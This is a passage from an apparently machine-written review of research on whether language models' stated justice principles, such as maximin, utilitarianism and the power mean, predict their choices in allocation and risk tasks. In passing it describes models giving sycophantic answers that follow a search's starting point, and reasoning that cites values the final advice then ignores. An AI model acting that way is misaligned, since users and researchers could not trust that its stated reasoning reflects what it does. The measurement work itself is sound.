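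The 56 values include equality, social justice and wealth, and inequality is one of the topics. But Shen and colleagues define equality as equal opportunity for all, which is compatible with very unequal incomes. Someone could always act on that value and still prefer (80, 50, 20) to (50, 35, 30). The actions are everyday ones described in the first person, such as deciding which health care provider a family should use.

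### When a model may answer "it depends"

Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of neutral answers by varying whether 24 models could give them.

The models first said which of two values should take priority when they conflict, for every pair among 16 values that included truthfulness, privacy and justice. They then chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, mostly written from the point of view of an AI system. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. This produced two rankings per model, which Mahajan and colleagues compared with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the number of places between a value's positions in the two rankings,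 and there are no ties, the correlation for $n$ values is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Statements | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

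With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by almost six places, close to the six and a half expected by chance. At 0.7, they differ by about three and a half places. Llama's behaviour in the dilemmas was the same in both cases and only the method of collecting its statements changed, so part of the original gap came from that method.

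The likely reason is that a forced answer looks the same whether or not the model has a preference. Suppose a model consistently ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between justice and privacy. If it has to choose between the last two, it may name justice only because justice is listed first, and that answer raises justice in the ranking as much as a firm preference would. Allowing the answer "depends" removes such answers. The higher correlation therefore applies only to the priorities that models stated when they had that option, and they chose neither value in 48% to 100% of comparisons.

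Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too had the opposite effect, because many models then rarely chose an action, leaving too few choices to rank 16 values reliably. A correlation near zero in the last row is therefore poor evidence that models act against what they say, since it may only reflect how rarely they chose an action.

None of these correlations applies to distributive justice. Justice is a single item on the list, so the rankings show whether a model puts it above privacy, but not whether it thinks justice requires maximin or equal shares. The warning about format is still relevant, because a model with no preference between maximin and the utilitarian principle might name maximin when forced to choose and later pick (80, 50, 20). An experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model had acted against a principle it held.

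Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow that order strictly. This rarely helped, and it lowered the correlation for the Claude models. Following a strict order of 16 values is hard when several of them support each action. Earlier work they cite found that similar instructions improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. An instruction to follow one principle of distribution might work better, but that would need to be tested separately.

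### Reasoning before giving advice

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models act on their principles more often when they reason first. For each request for personal advice, a model stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning, and other models judged which values the advice promoted. The table gives F1 scores on 500 of the 4,941 requests, averaged over the three possible answers (encourage, discourage and neutral).

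| Model | Direct advice | After reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made three models slightly less consistent and Gemini slightly more so. Rakshit and colleagues call the drop in consistency *pseudo-deliberation*, the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour. GPT-4o, for example, often mentioned power or achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. This omission may be less of a failure than the name suggests, since someone who considers a value and decides it is unimportant in this case has deliberated properly. The scoring also treats any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so a model that endorsed five values but gave short, practical advice would lose points.

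Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. When a group of models compared GPT-4o's direct advice with its stated values and rewrote the advice, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds. Rewriting the reasoning raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444. The same kind of automated judge guided the rewriting and scored the result, which favours the method. But people in a blind comparison also preferred the rewritten advice in about two thirds of the cases where they had a preference.

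All of this concerns broad values in conversation. A benevolence score can't distinguish someone who favours maximin from a utilitarian, because both want to do good but disagree about how to distribute the benefits. The reasoning prompts also didn't instruct the model to write down a principle of justice and apply it to a set of numbers, which is a much narrower task.

### Frameworks for sharing hospital care

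Assigning a model a principle avoids having to find out which one it holds. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of agents running on Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent received passages from philosophers, such as Mill for utilitarianism, Rawls for maximin and Ronald Dworkin for egalitarianism. The frameworks also included *prioritarianism* (Derek Parfit's view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are) and care ethics (which emphasises dependency and relationships).

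In half of the 600 debates, the other agent had no assigned framework, and in the rest it had orders to favour patients by race, age, sex and similar traits. The debates used 50 groups of patients. After three rounds, each agent submitted its final division of intensive-care places, ventilators, two medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots.

Most of the measures are based on the share of a patient's needs for which she receives anything. A patient who needs surgery, medicine and nursing but gets only medicine and nursing scores two thirds. Expected survival is that share times the patient's chance of survival, summed over all eight patients. The table gives average scores for five of the six assigned frameworks when the partner had no assigned framework.

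| Assigned framework | Expected survival | Lowest share of needs met | Gini coefficient of nursing hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.504 | 0.268 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.668 | 0.302 |
| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.673 | 0.264 |
| Prioritarian | 5.541 | 0.743 | 0.227 |
| Care ethics | 5.395 | 0.703 | 0.131 |

The three measures correspond to the utilitarian, Rawlsian and egalitarian frameworks respectively, but none of the agents assigned these frameworks scored best on its own measure. Prioritarian agents achieved higher expected survival than utilitarian agents and a higher minimum than Rawlsian agents. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models lean towards prioritarianism even without being told to.

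Chaki and colleagues also report that the prioritarian framework fitted poorly and the egalitarian one fitted better. That result comes from a different measure, which they designed for care ethics and which gives extra weight to patients who are vulnerable because of their age, gender and similar traits. Against a biased partner, prioritarian agents scored 0.657 on it and egalitarian agents 0.851. Because the measure was designed for care ethics, these scores are weak evidence that the prioritarian agents misapplied their principle, and they don't establish that the egalitarian agents applied theirs well.

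A simpler explanation than a hidden leaning is that one unit of medicine meets a need as fully as fifteen units do, so an agent that gives everybody a little of everything they need can raise both expected survival and the lowest share. Agents with any of these five frameworks did better than their partners on all three measures. Reading moral philosophy of any kind may have led them to spread care more widely. Some of the differences in the table may also be due to chance, because Chaki and colleagues tested each agent against its partner rather than comparing the frameworks with each other.

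The survival figures are hard to reconcile with the described set-up. Chaki and colleagues report drawing each patient's chance of survival uniformly between 0 and 1. Eight such chances add up to 4 on average, and no allocation can score higher than their sum, yet every average in the table is close to or above 5. Either the actual chances were higher or something is wrong with the scores.

One published debate with a utilitarian agent contains two kinds of error. At first, the agent assigned the two surgery slots to patients with survival chances of 76% and 89%, and it distributed exactly the 45 available units of one medicine. By the end, it had accepted its partner's proposal to move the second slot from the patient with an 89% chance to one with a 13% chance. This lowers expected survival as the study measures it, although a doctor might treat multiple fractures before a planned joint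 replacement. The agent had also allocated 50 units of the medicine, and its partner 53. The agent was evidently able to stay within the supply, as it did in the first round, but exceeded it when revising.

The search for the utilitarian agent's philosophical passages also used terms a utilitarian wouldn't use, including "maximin" and "worst-off protection" in the last round. If the search returned the wrong ideas, the agent never had a clear utilitarian instruction to follow.

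### An instruction that GPT-4 ignored

Moral dilemmas with two options test more cleanly whether a model follows an assigned principle, because they require almost no calculation. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 versions of the trolley problem and similar cases, in which saving several people usually means sacrificing one. They asked each question 25 to 100 times. Some prompts told the model to decide on utilitarian grounds, so that the number of lives counts. Others told it to decide on deontological grounds, under which nobody may trade one person's life for others, or to balance the two.

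Without such instructions, the models were much more utilitarian than people, so a utilitarian instruction is a weak test. A model that ignored it would still seem to obey. The deontological instruction goes against the models' usual answers, and GPT-4 essentially ignored it. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer but often refused to decide. The newest of the three, o3-mini, followed the deontological instruction but did not balance the two approaches when told to.

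These choices were about whether to sacrifice someone, not how to divide something. So GPT-4's answers give no reason to expect that it, or any later model, would ignore an instruction to apply maximin to a table of incomes. In the simulated company, most models did well when they had a single goal, either revenue or equal pay. An experimenter who assigns a principle should include one that conflicts with the model's default choices. Otherwise, the experiment can't show whether the model followed the principle or would have made the same choices without it.

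### Three causes of a gap

Suppose a model says that justice requires maximin but chooses P (80, 50, 20) over Q (50, 35, 30). It may not be committed to maximin, and may have given a stock answer or guessed because the format required an answer. It may have misapplied the principle, for instance by taking "help the worst-off" to mean raising the total so that there is more to share. Or it may have been unable to compute the result, which is unlikely with two options and three people but quite likely when it has to find the right division among hundreds.

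Each cause predicts a different pattern of answers.

| Test, each in a separate conversation | No commitment | Misapplied principle | Unable to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which principle is just? (several wordings, "it depends" allowed) | Often changes or abstains | Maximin | Maximin |
| Which of P and Q does maximin select? | Q | P | Q |
| Find the division whose lowest share is highest, among hundreds | Can succeed | Can succeed | Fails |
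| Which is more just, P or Q? | Not predictable from its statement | P | Q |

The third test describes the goal in plain terms without naming the principle, so a model that misunderstands maximin can still pass it. The wording of the first test also matters. A model can endorse maximin in every version because it has learned a stock answer, and then only the last row would show that it isn't committed to the principle. The causes can overlap, so a model that fails several tests may have more than one problem.

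Some of the existing studies fit this scheme better than others. Many of the neutral answers that Mahajan and colleagues collected seem to show a lack of commitment, at least to any general order of values. GPT-4 may have misunderstood the deontological instruction or given it little weight, since an arithmetic error cannot explain its response. Asking the model what a deontologist would do in each case would help to distinguish these two explanations. Philosophers who reject utilitarianism disagree about whether a bystander may divert the trolley, so some answers that look utilitarian may have been reasonable applications of the instruction.

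In the hospital debate, the agents allocated more medicine than was available because they lost track of the numbers. The agent that gave up the surgery slot may have misapplied utilitarianism or conceded to the other agent, and the debate format makes it hard to tell which. Having each agent allocate alone first would rule out concessions, and having a program reject any division that exceeds the supply would prevent over-allocation. The division problems are a clearer example of inability, because GPT-4o usually failed to equalise two people's values even when the prompt told it to.

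A calculator or a list of finished divisions should therefore close a gap that comes from poor arithmetic, and a worked example may help a model that misunderstands the principle. Neither would help much if the model has no commitment to the principle it states. It might apply some principle more accurately, but its statement would still not predict which one.

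## Whether one principle can explain a model's choices

A model's choices could follow a single principle even if the model states a different one, or none. A researcher can check this by ignoring the statements and looking for one rule that reproduces all the choices. Testing only the utilitarian principle and maximin would miss the positions between them, so economists use a formula that covers the whole range.

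### A scale from the average to the minimum

The formula is the *power mean* of the payoffs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$W(p)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Someone with a given *p* picks the distribution with the highest *W*. At *p* = 1, *W* is the average, so she follows the utilitarian principle. Low payoffs count for more as *p* falls, and *W* approaches the lowest payoff as *p* approaches negative infinity, which gives maximin. (At *p* = 0, the geometric mean replaces the formula.) The table applies this to the menu of P (80, 50, 20), Q (50, 35, 30), R (25, 25, 25) and S (66, 33, 11).

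| Option | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 | *p* = −5 | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50.0 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 24.9 | 20 |
| Q | 38.3 | 37.4 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 30 |
| R | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25 |
| S | 36.7 | 28.8 | 22.0 | 13.7 | 11 |

P ranks highest when *p* is above about −0.95, and Q ranks highest below that. R and S never rank highest, because for each of them another option gives everyone more. If a model reliably picks R or S, its choices must reflect a consideration outside this family, such as equality or desert.

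One choice between P and Q only shows which side of −0.95 a model's *p* is on. Adding (60, 45, 27) as a third option narrows the range, because a model would now pick P if its *p* is above about −0.3, the new option if it is between −0.3 and −3.3, and Q if it is lower. But someone with a floor of 25 would pick the new option too. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could offer (60, 45, 27) against (100, 27, 27). Someone with the floor would pick (100, 27, 27), which has the higher average. The two options have the same geometric mean, so anyone with a negative *p* would prefer (60, 45, 27). If a model picks (60, 45, 27) from the larger menu but then picks (100, 27, 27) over it, no single *p* fits both choices, though a floor would explain them.

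Multiplying every payoff by ten is another check. The power mean still ranks the options the same way, but a fixed floor of 25 no longer excludes any of them, so the choice under that rule changes to P.

This formula also describes a self-interested chooser behind the veil of ignorance who is equally likely to end up in any position. In her case, *p* equals 1 − *g*, where *g* is her risk aversion. An estimate of *p* meant to measure fairness therefore has to come from an impartial allocator's choices.

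### Searching for *p* one question at a time

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, estimate *p* with questions that depend on the model's earlier answers. Their outcomes are losses, such as harm to different groups in a disaster. If group $g$ has weight $w_g$ and loses $s_g$, the total harm is

$$M_p=\left(\sum_g w_g s_g^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p\geq 1,$$

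and the chooser wants it as low as possible. Using losses reverses the scale. At *p* = 1 only the average loss matters, and as *p* rises the largest loss comes to dominate. Becquey and colleagues call a high *p* egalitarian, but its limit is maximin, since it looks only at whoever loses most.

Suppose there are two equal groups. Either both lose 6, or one loses 8 and the other loses nothing. The unequal outcome has the lower average loss, and a chooser prefers it if her *p* is below 2.4. If both groups lose $L$ instead of 6, the switch comes where $8^p/2=L^p$, which gives

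$$p=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(8/L)}.$$

Each answer narrows the range of possible values for *p*. If a model prefers the shared loss of 6, its *p* is above 2.4, and the next question can raise the shared loss to 7, where the preference switches at a *p* of 5.2. If it prefers the unequal outcome, its *p* is below 2.4, and the next question can lower the shared loss to 5, where the preference switches at 1.5.

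Becquey and colleagues divide the range of *p* according to how much the rules disagree. Simply halving the range would waste questions, because rules with a high *p* are nearly identical. With two equal groups and losses between 0 and 1, the harm scores for *p* = 1 and *p* = 2 can differ by up to 0.207, while those for *p* = 50 and *p* = 100 can differ by only 0.007. Their searches took at most ten questions on average and never more than 25.

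The study tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, and ran 100 searches from each end of the scale. In the disaster scenario, the estimates for all four models were roughly utilitarian when the search started at *p* = 1. When it started at infinity, the estimates tended to put more weight on the largest loss. A model with one stable *p* should have given the same estimate from both ends.

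Fast convergence is not evidence of a stable principle, because this kind of search produces an estimate even if the model answers at random. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models stuck to the starting position because of sycophancy, the tendency to say what a user seems to want to hear. That is possible, although a bare choice between two outcomes gives little hint of what the user wants. A simpler possibility is that one early wrong answer excludes the correct range, and the search never returns to it. A researcher could avoid both problems by asking a fixed set of questions in random order, each in a separate conversation, and then estimating *p* and the error rate from all the answers at once.

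### Whether there is a preference to measure

It makes sense to check that a model's choices are consistent enough to reflect a preference before estimating one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran this check for attitudes to risk. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. For the seven open-weight models, they could read each letter's internal score. The difference between two scores determines the odds of choosing one letter over the other, so a single run shows how strongly the model favors one option. For the other five models, they asked the same questions repeatedly.

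They assume that a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, is worth

$$V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2),$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more risk aversion. Take a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 10% and 30%. The risky portfolio is better if $\beta$ is below 5/875, or about 0.0057.

The table gives each model's estimated $\beta$ and three consistency scores, each of which is 1 for a perfectly consistent chooser. The score for identical options falls to 0 if the model always picks the same letter when A and B are the same portfolio. Among cases where a model prefers one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, the ranking score is the share in which it also prefers the first to the third. The last score measures how stable the odds between two options are when a clearly worse third option is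 added. A score of 0.5 means the odds changed threefold.

| Model | Identical options | Ranking | Worse third option | Risk aversion $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
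| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

All twelve models were risk-averse, and all favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk whenever one was available. Based on these estimates, GPT-4o would choose the safe portfolio in the example and Claude 4.6 Sonnet would choose the risky one. The low scores in the fourth column look worse than they are, because a shift from 99:1 to 97:3 also counts as a threefold change even though it hardly ever changes the choice.

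The ranking scores look good partly because Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged out the effect of position. They also counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same position after the two portfolios were swapped, and so switched to the other portfolio. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of the time when the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences.

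This is a serious problem for adaptive questioning, which closes in on the point where the chooser is indifferent. A model is therefore most likely to answer by position in the later questions of a search for *p*. Becquey and colleagues do not report swapping the order of their options, so position could have contributed to their results.

Rewording the question also changed some estimates. Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.011 to 0.004 in two other wordings, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.009 to almost zero when the prompt listed the options in a compact format. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Rewording can therefore change one model's estimate by as much as the difference between the most and least cautious models in the table.

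When four small models reasoned before answering, their position bias grew relative to the weight they put on returns. Dividing the bias by that weight gives the value of a favoured position in expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14 with it. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias also switched to the option listed last.

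The headline figures overstate how well the formula fits. It explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' leanings on the pairs Buchanan and Foster had selected to make $\beta$ easy to estimate, but only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. The estimates of $\beta$ changed little between the two sets.

Buchanan and Foster also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to have a $\beta$ of 0.0001 and the other 0.0045. On new questions they recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, so their method can find a single preference when one exists. But the models trained only on the preference were still sensitive to a worse third option, scoring 0.36 and 0.59, so a model with a known preference can still fail some of the tests. The scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80 only after they trained the models for that kind of consistency as well.

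These portfolios belong to one investor, so none of this measures fairness. But it does provide the private gambles needed to distinguish caution about risk from concern for justice in choices made behind a veil. Nobody seems to have trained a model to a known *p* in the same way.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

A fitted principle can be wrong because the model chose badly. If a model gives little to a partner, it may not care about the partner, or it may have failed to see that giving would pay off later. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once for three recent models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. If the model receives *X*, its partner *Y* and the environment *E*, the outcome is worth, apart from a scaling constant,

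$$U=\theta_m\big[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_aY\big]-\theta_{eq}|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E,$$

where $\theta_m$, the size of $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ add up to 1. The *altruism* parameter $\theta_a$ is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's payoff, and $\theta_{eq}$ is the weight on inequality.

When only money is at stake, this formula includes three of the principles as special cases. It becomes the utilitarian principle when the money weight is split evenly ($\theta_a$ = ½) and inequality has no weight, and the equality principle when $\theta_{eq}$ = 1. It becomes maximin when $\theta_a$ = ½, $\theta_m$ = ⅔ and $\theta_{eq}$ = ⅓, because the lower of two payoffs equals half their sum minus half the difference between them. The formula has no term for desert.

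The probability of choosing option *a* from *m* options is

$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\frac{e^{kU_a}}{\sum_b e^{kU_b}}+\frac{\epsilon}{m}.$$

A higher *k* means the model chooses the better option more reliably, and $\epsilon$ is how often it picks at random. In games with several rounds, the researchers also estimate how much the model discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead and how strongly it tends to repeat its last move.

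Abels and colleagues collected language models' choices in 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five of their own design, and in three games with a scripted partner. In one game players contribute to a common good, in another they pay to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out. Without instructions about what to value, the models gave their own and their partner's payoffs about equal weight in the tests, but their altruism was close to zero in the games.

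The inequality weight was close to zero in both settings, which is evidence that these models follow neither the equality principle nor maximin. The method can detect a strong dislike of inequality, since models told to care only about equality had an average estimate of 0.98 in the games, but it may miss weaker preferences. Models told to give half their weight to *increasing* inequality had an estimate of −0.27 instead of −0.5, so a mild dislike of inequality might also produce an estimate near zero. Cook and colleagues' high estimates of inequality aversion came from other models and may partly reflect a habit of offering half.

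The games also show that a model's behaviour can be misleading about its preferences. Partners often did well in the game with a shared loss, even though the models gave the partners' payoffs almost no weight, because a player who pays to prevent the loss also protects herself. An observer who looked only at the partner's payoff would overestimate the model's altruism.

Poor planning cannot fully explain the gap between tests and games. In the last round there is nothing left to plan, yet all three models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from mistakes. They also described each game in only one way, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

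### What a good fit can show

A rule with enough adjustable parts will fit almost any set of choices. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells a model to offer between 6 and 9 dollars at random. This prompt could match what people give away when they have 20 dollars, but it makes no sense when they have only 5. An instruction to be self-interested but fair could work for both amounts. Manning and Horton therefore fit prompts to people's choices in one set of games and test them in games with different rules.

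One of Manning and Horton's applications uses two-person allocation choices that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin originally gave to people. For example, someone might choose between 40 each and an unequal split of 40 for herself and 75 for the other person. Self-interest and maximin don't distinguish between these options, while the equality principle favors 40 each and the utilitarian principle favors the unequal split. If the unequal split leaves her with only 37, self-interest and maximin also favor 40 each. Manning and Horton added numerical weights for self-interest and dislike of inequality to GPT-4o's prompt and adjusted them to match the human data. The resulting agents predicted new participants' choices substantially better than GPT-4o did without instructions.

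This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's default choices in such allocations already matched people's. It doesn't show which principle GPT-4o follows by default, because the instructions supplied the weights. In another application, Manning and Horton matched human choices with a mixture of prompts, each describing a different depth of strategic reasoning. A mixture can reproduce the spread of answers in a population, but it could also reproduce the spread in one model's repeated answers without the model having several principles. Prompts based on historical figures and personality types sometimes matched people in one version of a game but failed in others. An estimate of *p* should likewise be tested by whether it predicts choices in a setting that wasn't used to estimate it.

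### Four accounts of the choices

A model might follow one principle and make random errors. It might use several principles, each with a fixed probability of being applied on a given run. The principle it follows might depend on context, such as one for wages and another for medicine. Or it might respond mainly to surface cues such as labels and the order of the options. These accounts predict different results when a researcher changes one thing at a time.

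| Change | One noisy principle | Mixture of principles | Principle chosen by context | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, repeated | Answers vary mainly when options are close | Answers split whenever the principles disagree | Same answer, apart from errors | Mostly the same answer |
| Same payoffs, options reordered or relabelled | No change | Same split | No change | Answer changes |
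| Same payoffs, different setting | Same *p* | Same split | *p* changes | Changes only if the cues do |
| New payoffs, same setting | Fitted *p* predicts the choice | Fitted split predicts the choice | The setting's *p* predicts the choice | Fitted *p* predicts poorly |

Random errors and a mixture of principles can produce the same choices on a single menu. Suppose a model picks R, the equal split of 25 each, in 30% of its answers and P or Q in the rest. If those choices of R are errors, they should become rarer when R falls to 10 each, because choosing R then gives up more. If the model instead applies the equality principle in 30% of its runs, it should keep choosing R just as often.

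The hardest account to defend across settings is that a model follows one principle with some random error. Abels and colleagues' models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own in one setting and hardly any in the other, and that change is too large and systematic to be random error. GPT-4o seldom constructed an equitable division but usually selected one from a short menu, although much of that gap arises because constructing a division is harder. The account does better within a narrow task. The portfolio choices were mostly consistent once the researchers had averaged out the effect of position, and a single $\beta$ predicted many of them.

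There is some evidence that individual models mix principles, following one in some runs and another in others. Claude 4.1 Opus's runs in the simulated company fell into two separate groups, whereas a model aiming for one compromise and making errors would have scored mostly in the middle. Deepseek-r1 chose the most unequal society in some runs and the equal one in others, which also fits a mixture better than any single level of caution. But a mixture with fixed probabilities can't explain why the split changes with the setting.

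A principle that varies with context explains more of the results. Several models kept nearly everything when playing for a client but gave away about half when playing on their own behalf, and models let chance decide who got a kidney but considered responsibility when dividing money. Abels and colleagues also found that estimates from one game usually helped to predict choices in the others, as they should if the games form a single context. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they tested models that had explicit instructions about what to value, and those instructions carried over from game to game. The account can also fit any result if every change in wording counts as a new context, so researchers have to say in advance which settings should share a principle.

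Surface cues affect the models' choices, as shown by their preference for the word "moderate" over better social mobility and by the position effects in the portfolio study. But cues cannot be the whole explanation, because position never determined the choice when one portfolio was better in both respects. Cues seem to have the most influence when the options are close.

For the models tested so far, the most plausible explanation combines two of these accounts. The setting largely determines which rule a model applies, and surface cues often determine the choice when that rule leaves the options nearly tied. A direct test would estimate *p* for one model as an impartial allocator in several settings, with several wordings of each and every option in every position. If *p* differed much more between settings than between wordings, context would be the better explanation. If it differed about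 as much between wordings as between settings, there would be little reason to attribute any principle to the model.
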